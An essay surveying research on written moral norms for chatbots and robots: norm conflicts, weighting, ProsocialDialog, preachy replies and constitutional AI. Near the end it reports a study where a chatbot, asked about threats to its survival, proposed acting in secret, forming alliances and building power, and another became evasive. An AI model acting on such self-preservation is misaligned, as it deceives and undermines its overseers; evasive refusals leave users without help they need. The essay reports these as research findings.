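Joyce illustrates the point with an example from the philosopher John Horty. One norm forbids eating with your fingers, and another requires eating asparagus with your fingers if someone serves it to you. Nothing indicates who issued either norm or when, but a reader can see that the asparagus norm is the exception. To prefer "It is okay to punch a friend who stole from you" over rule 1 on grounds of specificity, a program must still know that punching is a way of injuring. Specificity also can't settle an intersecting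 conflict, because neither rule is more specific than the other.

Olson and colleagues argue that when norms conflict, the more recent one prevails, and that specificity only appears to matter. Their argument depends on which other acts a norm covers. A prohibition extends to more specific acts, so if you can't cook, you can't cook vegetables. A duty extends only to more general acts, so if you must wear a helmet, you must wear head protection, but a duty to cook is not a duty to cook vegetables. "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables" are therefore compatible, since you can cook something else. The specific prohibition holds whichever came first, without overriding the duty.

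When two norms genuinely conflict, the outcome depends on which came first. If someone tells you not to cook vegetables and later says that you must help cook them, the later instruction creates an exception. If the duty comes first, the later prohibition cancels it. The researchers build this into a version of deontic logic in which an inference from a norm no longer holds if the same speaker later contradicts it. They prove that this logic gives the intended answer for each type of conflict.

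When an intersecting conflict involves a prohibition, the prohibition holds regardless of order. This gives a plausible answer for the punch. If it is unacceptable to injure people and okay to get back at a thief, the narrator may get back at the friend but not by injuring him, because permission to do something rarely extends to every way of doing it.

The calculus describes one person whose instructions change over time, and leaves merging different people's norms to future work. A corpus is a collection of different people's norms, in no meaningful order. When two workers disagree about revenge, neither has changed their mind, so it would be odd to favor whichever rule was submitted last.

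Preferring the newer rule can also give the wrong answer for established customs. If you learn the asparagus norm first and then hear "Don't eat with your fingers", the calculus cancels the exception. Most people would probably keep it, assuming that the general norm was never meant to cover asparagus. Preferring the more specific rule therefore remains useful for rules of thumb, but only in the minority of conflicts where one rule clearly covers a subset of the other's situations.

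With many rules, a program also has to decide which combination to keep. Joyce draws each norm as a point and joins those that conflict, then colours all the points so that joined points have different colours. Norms of the same colour don't conflict, so the program can compare these groups and keep the most important one, using whatever tie-breaker its designers choose. A refinement restricts a rejected norm instead of deleting it, so "Don't eat with your fingers" would still apply to everything except asparagus. If we add "It is okay to get back at someone who stole from you" to the four original rules, only one pair conflicts, so the program can keep the other three rules whatever it decides about that pair.

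### Weighing the rules

When tie-breakers fail, labels such as severity and anticipated agreement offer another way to decide. A program could multiply the two for each rule, add the products for rules that favour the punch, and subtract those for rules that oppose it. The following numbers are invented, with severity on the five-point scale of the Moral Integrity Corpus:

| Rule | Direction | Severity | Agreement | Product |
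|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable to injure a person | Against | 4 | 0.90 | −3.60 |
| 2. People should not steal | For | 3 | 0.95 | +2.85 |
| 3. Bad to betray a friend | For | 3 | 0.90 | +2.70 |
| 4. OK to want revenge | For | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 |

The total is +2.45, so the punch is justified. But rules 2 and 3 condemn the same theft, and small changes to how the program treats it reverse the verdict:

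| Change | Total | Verdict on the punch |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.45 | Justified |
| Count the theft once, by dropping rule 3 | −0.25 | Not justified |
| Count it once, but with a severity of 4 | +0.70 | Justified |
| Drop rules 2 and 3, because a theft does not license a punch | −3.10 | Not justified |

Changing the severity of the theft by one point is enough to reverse the result, and annotators often differ by at least that much. The result also depends on the number of rules, so a worker who expressed the same objection in three ways would triple its weight. The most important choice comes before the arithmetic, when the program marks rules 2 and 3 as "for". This treats a wrong by the friend as a reason to hit him, but whether it is one is the question the narrator needs answered.

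*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) proposes ranking norms first and using weights only to choose between norms of equal rank. If "do not injure people" ranks above all norms about property, no number of rules about theft can outweigh it. This solves the problem of repeated rules, but someone has to choose the ranks. The ranking is also rigid, so a tiny injury would matter more than the loss of someone's life savings.

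### Listing the considerations without a verdict

If the verdict depends heavily on the weights, a system could show people the competing considerations and leave the weighing to them. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) defend this approach in *Value Kaleidoscope* by appealing to value pluralism, the view that several values can be correct and still conflict, with no higher value to settle the conflict. Two people deciding whether to lie to protect a friend's feelings may choose differently because one gives more weight to honesty and the other to friendship, and a model trained to predict the average answer does not show this disagreement.

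The researchers had GPT-4 list values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi's website. Each of the 218,000 entries includes an explanation and a label for whether the consideration supports the action, opposes it or could do either. Three annotators checked a tenth of the data and unanimously approved 91% of the entries. They suggested a missing consideration only 0.35% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because people struggle to think of what a plausible list omits.

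The researchers then trained a model called Kaleido to produce such lists. For the punch, it might list physical safety and friendship as opposing it, and justice as either supporting or opposing it. Such a list shows that the dispute is about whether justice permits retaliation, which a single verdict would not show.

Kaleido can also give a verdict by multiplying each consideration's relevance by its direction and adding the results, so a user can see what each consideration contributed and remove any they reject. On examples from Social Chemistry 101, its verdicts matched the annotators' labels only 48% of the time, barely more than always choosing the most common label (47%). Recalibrating the output raised this to 63%, still well below the 78% scored by Delphi, which was trained on such data. People preferred Kaleido's lists of considerations to GPT-4's, so a good list evidently does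 not guarantee good weights. The relevance scores used as weights correlated at only about 0.3 with the share of people who considered a value relevant.

Lists can make a one-sided case look balanced. Sorensen and colleagues tested for this with 20 extreme situations and found no contrived arguments for terrible acts or against admirable ones. Milder cases are less reassuring. For a driver who honks ten times after another car cuts in, Kaleido's output includes a "duty to express displeasure", which few people would recognise as a duty. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to punch a friend may take a list that sets justice against safety as permission.

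A system could therefore give a verdict when the considerations mostly point one way and a list of them when they don't. Sorensen and colleagues found that Kaleido's verdicts were less certain for cases that other researchers designed to be ambiguous, and for judgments in Social Chemistry 101 that annotators expected fewer than half of people to accept. The second test is imperfect because a judgment that only 1% of people accept is unpopular rather than controversial. But the general approach seems right for a system that only gives advice, since people can disagree with a list and still find it useful.

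### When a system has to act

A robot cannot leave the choice open in this way, because doing nothing is also a choice. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe a cleaning robot whose four norms are to keep the rooms clean, avoid damage to itself, prevent harm to people, and not talk to people while they are speaking. Standard planning methods look for the plan most likely to satisfy every norm. If the norms conflict, that probability is zero for every plan, so a plan that interrupts a conversation scores the same as one that lets somebody get hurt.

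Their solution lets the robot temporarily suspend a norm and incur a penalty. They set the penalties by hand, at 1 for cleanliness, 5 for interrupting, 200 for damage and 40,000 for injury. If someone in the middle of a conversation is about to step into a harmful spill, interrupting with a warning carries a far smaller penalty than allowing the injury. The robot can also explain its behavior by naming the norm it suspended. The numbers are as arbitrary as those for the punch, but they are explicit, and in cases like the spill, almost any sensible numbers would give the same answer.

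Language models might infer such priorities without anybody setting them. *Where Norms and References Collide*, published in February 2026, tests this with a benchmark called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context). Each question describes a scene with five to eight objects and an ambiguous request, such as "hand me the mug". The right mug is a clean one if the task is serving drinks and a dirty one if the task is cleaning. Seven of the nine question categories involve a single norm, and the other two involve conflicts, such as whether to deal with a hazard or a dirty item first when tidying. The researchers generated 1,000 questions for each category by varying 51 scenes they had tested on people.

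| Model | Scene only | Scene and formal description | Scene, formal description and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Average of 12 models | 44.2% | 44.1% | 70.5% |

The researchers conclude that models lack knowledge of these norms but can follow them when told. The evidence that they can follow them is strong, at least for the larger models. GPT-4.1 made about 36 mistakes in 9,000 questions with the norms in its prompt, so it must have answered at least 98% of the conflict questions correctly. However, the prompt probably included the priorities themselves, such as dealing with hazards before dirty items. If so, the result is less impressive, because the model only had to apply a solution it was given.

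The claim that models lack the knowledge is harder to assess, because people often missed the intended answer too. On average across the 51 original scenes, only half of their responses named the intended object and nothing else. Another third named it along with other objects, as the task allowed. For the two types of conflict, exact matches fell to 37% and 31%, and agreement between participants was no better than chance. The researchers had already discarded scenes where another object was the most popular answer. GPT-4.1's 57% may therefore reflect ambiguous questions as much as missing knowledge of norms. GPT-4.1 was also the strongest model tested, and later models may do better.

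If people disagree about whether to pick up the hazard or the dirty plate first, even a more capable model cannot find the right answer by predicting their answers. The robot's designers have to choose a priority, and the SNIC results suggest that writing it into the prompt is an effective way to make a model follow it. A written priority also gives the people who live with the robot something specific to object to.

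## Using a rule of thumb to guide a chatbot's reply

A chatbot can also use a rule of thumb to decide what to say. Chatbots needed such guidance in 2022. Kim and colleagues report that when a user wrote "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", GPT-3, BlenderBot and OPT (a language model from Meta) all condoned it. The researchers blame the training data, in which speakers mostly agreed with each other.

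Developers usually trained a classifier to detect such remarks and had the chatbot change the subject with a stock reply such as "Do you want to talk about something else?" This interrupts the conversation and can shut down harmless discussions of race or gender if the classifier reacts to the topic. Kim and colleagues wanted a chatbot that would stay on the subject and object politely. They grounded the reply in a rule of thumb, which means the chatbot produced it from an explicit rule as well as from the conversation.

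### Building ProsocialDialog

To learn to use a rule of thumb in its replies, a model needs examples of people responding well to objectionable remarks. Writing such remarks could have distressed crowdworkers, so for the ProsocialDialog dataset, GPT-3 wrote the remarks and the workers wrote the replies.

About 62% of the conversations start from a situation in Social Chemistry 101, and the rest from an ethics benchmark or a collection of toxic social media posts. GPT-3 turned short descriptions into remarks, such as "I'm not going to get treatment for my sick child". It then drafted a question about the speaker's reasons and an answer, which was usually as troubling as the opening. A worker picked one or two rules from a list, or wrote new ones, and based a reply on them. The instructions asked for empathy and a better alternative, not just criticism. GPT-3 responded, a worker replied again,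 and the conversation ended after at most six turns. Other workers then checked the conversations for incoherent or harsh replies, and the researchers had 14% redone after the first check.

The speaker in GPT-3's lines sometimes gives in very easily. When this speaker plans to set off a fire alarm as a prank, the worker calls it a mean way to waste time, and the speaker agrees at once. The corpus therefore shows how these workers would correct someone, but it is not evidence that the correction would work on a person.

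Three workers also labelled each of the troubling speaker's turns according to what the chatbot should do next. "Needs caution" covers rude, biased or unethical behaviour. "Needs intervention" covers emergencies in which a human should step in, such as threats of violence. Everything else is "casual". The researchers combined the three votes like this:

| Votes | Final label |
|---|---|
| Three for casual | Casual |
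| One for caution, two for casual | Possibly needs caution |
| Two for caution, one for casual | Probably needs caution |
| Three for caution | Needs caution |
| At least one for intervention | Needs intervention |

One worker who sees an emergency therefore outvotes two who see an ordinary conversation.

### From a message to a reply

Kim and colleagues trained two models on the corpus. Canary writes safety labels and rules, and Prost writes replies. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about the plan to pull the fire alarm. With Canary, the reply takes three steps:

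1. Canary reads the conversation and writes a label followed by a rule, such as "needs caution" and "It's wrong to pull a fire alarm when there's no fire." (These are the workers' own label and rule for the remark.) If the label is "casual", Canary writes no rule and the chatbot replies as usual.
2. A program adds the rule to the prompt of another model, such as GPT-3. The prompt introduces a conversation between two speakers and adds that the second "is trying to gently explain" the rule.
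3. The model writes the second speaker's next line.

Prost can do without Canary. One version writes its own rule and then its reply, so the probability of the two together is

p(r, u | c) = p(r | c) · p(u | r, c)

where c is the conversation, r the rule and u the reply. Either factor can let the user down, since Prost may write a poor rule or may write a reply that doesn't follow a good one.

Kim and colleagues kept Canary separate from the chatbot so that a developer could update it when norms change, without retraining the chatbot. This works for GPT-3 with Canary. The version of Prost that writes its own rules learned them in training, so it would need retraining unless somebody supplied the rule.

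Canary has three versions, each a T5 model first trained on a different collection of moral judgments. The version that started with Delphi's training data chose the right safety label 77.1% of the time, compared with 73.4% for plain T5. The versions that started with Social Chemistry 101 (73.1%) and the Moral Integrity Corpus (74.0%) did about as well as plain T5. According to Ziems and colleagues, Delphi's data include all three collections that supplied ProsocialDialog's openings. Familiarity with that material may explain part of the lead, although Kim and colleagues kept the collections' original split between training and test data. Some errors are unavoidable because a single worker's vote separates "possibly" from "probably".

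### Which replies judges preferred

The fairest test of the rule compares two versions of Prost trained on the same conversations, one that writes a rule before its reply and one that writes only the reply. Judges saw both replies for 400 test cases. Overall, they preferred the reply with a rule 29.6% of the time and the one without a rule 21.9% of the time, with 48.3% ties. Excluding ties, the version with rules won 57% of the time.

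That advantage is small, and it was even smaller for prosociality, which a rule should improve most. The version with rules led on prosociality by 17.1% to 12.9%, a difference that could be due to chance if each case counts once. Judges found the version without rules slightly more respectful (10.9% to 9.7%).

Canary's rules made much more difference to GPT-3, which had no training on ProsocialDialog. On 600 test conversations that Canary had not labelled casual, judges preferred GPT-3's replies with the rules two to three times as often as its replies without them, both overall and for prosociality. With the rules, GPT-3 matched Instruct GPT-3, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, overall and beat it on prosociality.

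The rules may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt with a rule also includes an instruction to explain something gently, whereas the ordinary prompt includes no aim. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by testing irrelevant or random rules. Judges preferred the replies with Canary's rules by 55.7% to 28.4%, so the content of the rule matters. But an irrelevant rule can take a reply off topic, which makes a relevant one look better by comparison. A cleaner control would be a prompt to explain gently what is wrong with the remark, without any rule.

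### Disagreeing with real insults

Kim and colleagues also tested the models on offensive remarks from Reddit. Classifiers judged whether each reply agreed with the remark and whether the reply was itself offensive. A separate program searched the replies for toxic words:

| Share of replies | Prost with a rule | Prost without a rule | GPT-3 | Instruct GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree with the remark | 38.7% | 14.8% | 11.2% | 3.3% |
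| Agree with the remark | 4.6% | 7.3% | 18.6% | 6.7% |
| Flagged as offensive | 19.3% | 6.0% | 41.0% | 2.7% |
| Contain toxic words | 13.3% | 4.7% | 26.6% | 6.7% |

Instruct GPT-3 was rarely offensive but was neutral 90% of the time, and the researchers think users could take neutrality as approval. Prost with a rule disagreed far more often than any other model, but the classifier flagged its replies as offensive three times as often as replies from Prost without a rule.

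The researchers argue that the classifier flags replies such as "It's not right to think gays are animals" because it detects the insult but misses the "not" that rejects it. As evidence, they report negation words in 88% of the replies with a rule and 72% of those without. This shows that replies with a rule contain negation more often, but not that the flagged replies are the ones rejecting an insult.

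People could check by reading the flagged replies next to the original remarks and marking which replies insult anybody. An easier test is to reword those replies so that they reject the remark without repeating it ("It's not right to talk about gay people like that") and run the classifier again. If most of the flags disappear, the repetition caused them. Even then the flags would be partly right, since a gay reader might prefer not to see the insult again.

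A later experiment gives the explanation some indirect support. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of making OPT safer, showing it sample conversations and fine-tuning it on safe replies. An automatic classifier given both the message and the reply rated 78% of replies as safe when the model was shown samples and 74% when it was fine-tuned. A second classifier, given only the reply, favored the fine-tuned model, 95% to 89%. The researchers suspect that the second classifier mislabeled some objections to offensive remarks as offensive. The two classifiers were also trained differently, so context may not be the only reason their ratings differed.

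### Separating the rule from the training data

Prost with a rule beat plain GPT-3 by 75.2% to 10.7% overall, but Prost had been trained on ProsocialDialog and GPT-3 had not. Measuring how much the rules contribute requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

Meade and colleagues used the conversations without the rules. For each new message, a program found ten similar ProsocialDialog conversations and put them in OPT's prompt. The reverse comparison, with and without rules for a trained model, appears in two other studies. Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DialGuide*, trained a version of BART on safe replies, with no rules, with rules of thumb or with guidelines of the form "if x, then y". Das and Srihari (2024), in *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, trained a small T5 model to prefer acceptable replies to deliberately bad ones. For the T5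 model, a lower figure is better:

| What changed | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a rule first | Prost, trained | Preferred overall | 21.9% | 29.6% |
| Model writes a rule first | T5, trained | Replies needing intervention | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| Rules of thumb in training | BART, trained | Safe replies | 92.3% | 91.3% |
| If-then guideline in the prompt | BART, no safety training | Safe replies | 83.0% | 89.3% |
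| Ten sample conversations in the prompt | OPT | Judged more prosocial | 8.7% | 71.1% |
| Training on safe replies, without rules | BART | Safe replies | 83.0% | 92.3% |

Good examples made a large difference in every case, but a rule added little once the model had been trained on them. This is plausible because the workers who wrote ProsocialDialog's replies were already following rules, so a model that imitates those replies can learn what the rules recommend without being given them. Written guidance is more useful to a model without this training, as it was for GPT-3.

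None of the differences between trained models is very reliable. Gupta and colleagues had people rate only 100 test cases per model, too few to distinguish 91% from 92%, and trained the rule-of-thumb version on different conversations from the other versions. Das and Srihari used a classifier to count the replies needing intervention, and a similar classifier had helped choose their model's replies. In their tests on ordinary conversations, removing the rules doubled the share of replies needing intervention, from 0.9% to 1.8%, but raised the share with any kind of warning only from 13.7% to 15.4%. Removing the deliberately bad examples raised that share to 22.5%.

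Using examples also has drawbacks. Meade and colleagues conclude that safer replies were no less engaging, yet on ProsocialDialog their judges more often found plain OPT more engaging (46% to 35%). On another dataset, the model with examples was judged more engaging. Fine-tuning produced safe but dull replies, and some were odd. When asked whether black people are genetically inferior, one fine-tuned model generated a reply that called the question "a bit racist" and proposed an intervention for "this friend". Ten conversations also take up much more of a prompt than one sentence, and the researchers suggest that rules might be a more efficient substitute.

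Gupta and colleagues argue that an if-then guideline is better than a rule of thumb because the "if" specifies when a program should use it. The rule of thumb "It is bad to be racist" has no such condition and gives little idea of what to say. A guideline for the fire alarm might be "If someone is planning a false alarm, then mention what happens when people stop believing alarms." In human ratings, however, replies from models trained with guidelines followed their instructions only slightly more often than replies from models trained with rules of thumb (89.3% versus 86.0%). The gap was much wider when an automatic judge rated the replies (96.3% versus 61.7%), but that judge had been trained on examples with guidelines.

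### Wrong rules, false alarms and unshared norms

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Canary sometimes writes a rule unrelated to the conversation. Das and Srihari describe a similar case with their own rule generator, which writes "It's wrong to throw up in a car" after a user mentions that another driver opened a car door and vomited. Two of the chatbots they tested told the user to be angry with the driver. Their small T5 model did not use the rule and said it was sorry to hear that, which was better than any reply based on the rule.

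A relevant rule can also fail to guide the reply. In another of their examples, a user plans to keep twenty dollars that a shop assistant handed over by mistake, and the rule is that it's good to be honest. Cosmo, an open chatbot trained partly on ProsocialDialog, repeated the rule but approved of a plan that breaks it, replying that this was a good idea and that honesty is important.

A second model could catch some of these mistakes before the user sees them. Gupta and colleagues trained one to decide whether a reply follows a guideline. It was right 89% of the time in a test that included good replies that people had edited just enough to break the guideline. The test used casual conversations, so accuracy might be lower for sensitive ones.

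Canary also flags harmless talk, and this matters more in ordinary use than in tests on ProsocialDialog, where troubling remarks are common. In a hypothetical example, if 20 of 1,000 messages are troubling, and a classifier catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, then 49 of its 67 flags (73%) are false alarms. The voting scheme probably makes this worse, since a model trained on these labels learns to flag remarks that worried only one worker in three.

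In one conversation in the corpus, for example, a speaker wants to cut ties with a grandmother and an aunt. The label is "possibly needs caution", which means that one of the three workers saw a problem. The speaker explains that the two relatives broke off contact first, after the speaker had an abortion. The worker who replies says that family should always be there for one another no matter what. The worker sympathises only when the speaker adds that the relatives threw them out, and even then advises forgiveness.

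Many people would say that the relatives, not the speaker, needed correcting. The reply follows its rules about reconciling with family, but the method doesn't check whether the user has any reason to accept them. The workers lived in the United States, and most (62%) leaned liberal. Kim and colleagues leave to future research how such replies affect users with different values.

### Replies that preach

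Even a user who accepts the rule may resent hearing it from a chatbot. *Refusal Steering* (2025), a paper on controlling when models decline to answer, treats moral lecturing as a type of refusal, in which most of the reply explains why the question is a problem instead of answering it. This definition suits requests for information but is harder to apply when someone confesses to ignoring an overdose, because there is no question to answer and some comment on the behaviour seems appropriate. Such a reply probably becomes preachy through its tone or length, or by repeating a rule the user already knows.

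Judges in the tests of Prost rated respect, but they were reading someone else's conversation, so the tests hardly measured how the replies affected the person receiving them. In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked participants to play the offender by taking over one side of a real Reddit argument. Each participant talked to an automated moderator for three turns, then rated how fair and specific it was and whether it had made them more cooperative and respectful.

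Cosmo did worse than GPT-4 on all four measures, with or without Canary's rules. In one conversation about China's social credit system, Cosmo, when given a rule, told the user that this was "a pretty ignorant opinion" and later brought up Angela Merkel for no apparent reason. GPT-4 is a much more capable model, so Cosmo's worse results don't show that the rules did harm. The best version of GPT-4 had instructions to acknowledge people's frustration, offer counterarguments as questions and suggest specific alternatives, but even this version struggled to make people more cooperative or respectful.

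Other people who read the finished conversations thought the GPT-4 moderators had changed the offenders' behaviour less than the participants reported. A reader's opinion is therefore an uncertain guide to how a reply affects its recipient. However, the participants were acting, and someone who is really angry might react differently from what either group described.

In a comparison by Das and Srihari, judges found GPT-4, without special training, more respectful than the small T5 model by 79% to 8%, but more prosocial by only 34% to 29%. This suggests that a reply can sound less severe and still uphold a norm about as well.

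Models can become preachy without any written rules of thumb. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for its arguments about moral dilemmas. Between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, the model moved from exploring the issues to announcing verdicts. It wrote shorter sentences, with fewer words like "because" and more words like "must".

But counting such words would be a poor way to measure preachiness. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) reports that language models often label a passage as moralising because it contains a word like "duty" or "wrong", even in a neutral description or a quotation. Replies grounded in rules of thumb are full of these words, so an automatic judge would probably overestimate how preachy they are, much as the offensiveness classifier may have overcounted insults. The simplest measure is to ask the person who sent the message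 whether they felt lectured.

The prompt for GPT-3 included an instruction to explain the rule, and removing that instruction is one practical way to reduce preaching. A chatbot could instead use the rule without stating it, to avoid approving of the prank, and ask the user what they were hoping would happen.

### Later systems

ProsocialDialog stayed in use longer than the chatbots it was made for. *SODA* (2022) describes Cosmo, a chatbot whose developers included ProsocialDialog in its training data to help with sensitive subjects. Shahul ES's *Reddit confessions dataset* (2023) added material in the same format to Open-Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. Two small open models, trained on both datasets, do much the same job as Canary. Hugging Face's *SafetyBot* labels a question about baking a cake "casual" and writes no rule. Hugging Face's *Polyglot SafetyBot* labels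 a Spanish question about making a bomb "needs intervention" and writes a rule in English, "It's wrong to make a bomb." That rule is uncontroversial, but a model that learned its norms from English conversations may also apply American norms to a Spanish speaker's family quarrel.

*LLM360 K2* (2025) lists all of ProsocialDialog among the safety training data for an open model with 65 billion parameters. The list includes several other datasets, so it doesn't show how much ProsocialDialog contributed. According to *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025), the organisers of a 2025 competition on evaluating chatbots also supplied ProsocialDialog to participants.

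Other corpora, including *SocialDial* (2023), *NormGenesis* (2025) and the Chinese and American dialogues by Li and colleagues, apply norms to both speakers, not only to a user who needs correcting. *SocialDial* covers Chinese conversations and records the speakers' relationship and social distance along with the norm. *NormGenesis* has 10,800 dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean, and in a third of them somebody breaks a norm and then repairs the damage. A chatbot could learn from these repairs how to apologise for its own rudeness, which ProsocialDialog was not designed to teach.

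Some newer methods do not use a written rule. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) uses pairs of safe replies to 23,500 prompts, labelled by which reply better shows a given quality, and steers the model towards the chosen qualities as it writes. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) pairs disagreeable messages with warm, calming replies. Training on these pairs led to less harmful output than training on ordinary empathetic conversations, without any safety labels. The paper cites evidence that training on warm conversations can make models less accurate and more inclined to flatter users, so the disagreeable messages may be important to the method. These methods leave users and developers without a written rule to cite when they think a reply is wrong.

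OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes two open models that label content under any written policy a developer supplies and show the reasoning behind each label. The norms are in the policy rather than the training data. Canary had to learn its norms from thousands of conversations, so changing them meant retraining it. A developer using gpt-oss-safeguard can change the norms by editing the policy, for example to say that cutting ties with one's family needs no comment.

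## How general a written norm should be

Whoever writes a policy for a chatbot has to decide how many situations each line should cover. Annotators for Social Chemistry 101 had instructions to avoid rules that were too vague or too specific, so their rules occupy a fairly narrow band. Written norms can be much narrower or much broader. Here is the blender norm at five levels of granularity:

| Level | Wording | What the reader has to fill in |
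|---|---|---|
| Verdict on one case | Sam was rude to run the blender at 5am on Tuesday | Whether any other case is similar enough |
| Rule of thumb | It is rude to run a blender at 5am | Exceptions, such as a household that is already up |
| Topic guideline | Avoid making noise when your neighbours are likely to be asleep | What counts as noise, and when people sleep |
| Constitutional principle | Choose the response that shows the most consideration for other people | That noise is inconsiderate, and how it compares with Sam's wish for breakfast |
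| One general principle | Do what is good for humanity | Nearly everything |

A constitution here is a company's list of written principles for its chatbot, so the constitutional principle in the table concerns how a chatbot should reply, for instance when Sam asks whether to make a smoothie now.

More general norms cover more situations. The topic guideline applies to drills as well as blenders, and it includes the reason for the norm. However, a general norm covers a convention only for readers who already know it. Readers couldn't derive the German norm against drilling at noon on a Sunday from the guideline about sleep, and they could derive it from the principle about consideration only if they knew what Germans expect on Sundays.

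General norms are also less predictable and harder to check. Two strangers could easily agree on whether Sam ran a blender at 5am. They might disagree about whether his neighbours were likely to be asleep, and neither could prove that running the blender was bad for humanity. But a predictable verdict can still be wrong if the rule omits an exception.

The length of a set of norms also affects whether the public can scrutinize it. Nobody can read all 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry 101, let alone debate them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) count 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic published for its chatbot Claude in 2023. An interested member of the public could read that constitution and object to parts of it.

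### How constitutional AI uses principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles to produce training feedback, so that people don't have to label harmful replies by hand. The procedure, as described by He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, works like this:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request.
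2. A copy of the model criticises the answer in light of one principle, picked at random, and the original model rewrites the answer. They repeat this several times with different principles.
3. Developers train a new model on the rewritten answers, along with some ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes two answers to each of many requests, and a judge model decides which answer fits a randomly chosen principle better.
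5. Developers use these choices to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores.

Canary wrote a rule for a single turn of a conversation, whereas Constitutional AI changes the model's parameters, so the chatbot can follow a principle without having it in the prompt.

The judge receives one principle at a time, so the procedure never sets two principles against each other. A principle's weight depends partly on how often it comes up. The word "harmless" appears six times in Claude's 2023 constitution, which gives that idea extra weight whether or not anyone intended it. Adding up rules of thumb has the same weakness.

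### One general principle against twenty specific ones

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Anthropic researchers Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how well a single general principle, compared with specific ones, could guide what chatbots say about themselves. They wrote four specific principles against each of five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risks, and insistence on having an identity. For the general principle, they wrote nine versions of the idea that the chatbot should do what is best for humanity, including one about which response is "less risky for humanity in the long run".

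In the cleanest comparison, researchers trained two preference models on the same questions and pairs of answers, varying only the principles used to choose between the answers. They then tested both models on nine sets of about 1,000 items. A typical item asks whether the chatbot would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals, and a good preference model scores "no" above "yes".

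The specific principles did slightly better on average. The general principle nearly matched them on some traits, but on self-identity it led to the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to what is good for humanity. If so, it resembles the norm about Sunday drilling, which a reader also can't derive from a general principle alone.

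The general principle worked against these traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. The specific principles also worked much better at that size, but they could already handle some of the simpler traits at 52 billion. A model evidently needs to be more capable when it has to infer more of a norm's meaning.

On ordinary harmful content, the general principle did better than the specific ones. The test used 500 pairs of replies, and four crowdworkers had agreed on which reply in each pair was less harmful. The best preference model was trained using the general principle and 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits. It also outperformed a model trained on people's judgments of helpfulness and harm.

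The researchers also trained chatbots with these preference models and asked each one what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival. A chatbot trained with the original constitutional AI principles suggested acting in secret, forming alliances and building up its own power. One trained with the general principle, plus human feedback on helpfulness, said it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive. Crowdworkers found this chatbot about as helpful as the first and nearly as harmless. Without the feedback on helpfulness, a chatbot trained with the general principle eventually became evasive and referred people to human experts instead of answering.

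The principle was less general in practice than it sounds. Three of the nine wordings mention the AI's own interests or desires, which comes close to naming the traits tested, and the training questions were also about such traits. The result for ordinary harmful content is better evidence of generalisation, because neither the questions nor the principle focused on it. Kundu and colleagues see a "potentially huge problem" in leaving AI systems to interpret what is good for humanity, since the interpretation will depend on culture and probably vary by language and era.

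### Principles from the public

Huang and colleagues kept the principles general but had members of the public write them. They recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals they considered irrelevant, 275 statements remained.

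The researchers grouped participants by how they voted, which produced two opinion groups, and scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

The score for a statement s is the product of the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group g agrees with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. If 95% of one group and 20% of the other agree, the score is 0.19, so a large group can't impose a statement that a smaller one rejects. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, to match the company's constitution.

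The two constitutions share about half of their ideas. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models scored almost the same on language understanding (72.3% for the public's and 72.4% for the company's) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. Raters found a small difference in how harmful the models were, but the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which one did better.

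In one of their examples, a user complained about someone with too many items in a supermarket's express checkout line. The public's model recommended giving people the benefit of the doubt, and the company's model declined to make negative judgments about someone's shopping. An annotator for Social Chemistry 101 would more likely have written that it's rude to hold up the line. Both models had probably learned that norm from ordinary text, but principles about being friendly or inoffensive can keep a chatbot from applying it.

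Voting may also favour general statements. Ambiguous laws are easier to pass, as He and colleagues note, because each legislator can assume their preferred meaning. Similarly, "Choose the response that is most friendly" probably attracts more votes than a rule about whether a friendly chatbot should criticise people who hold up a line. High agreement on a principle is therefore weak evidence that people agree about the cases it covers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

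### From cases back to principles

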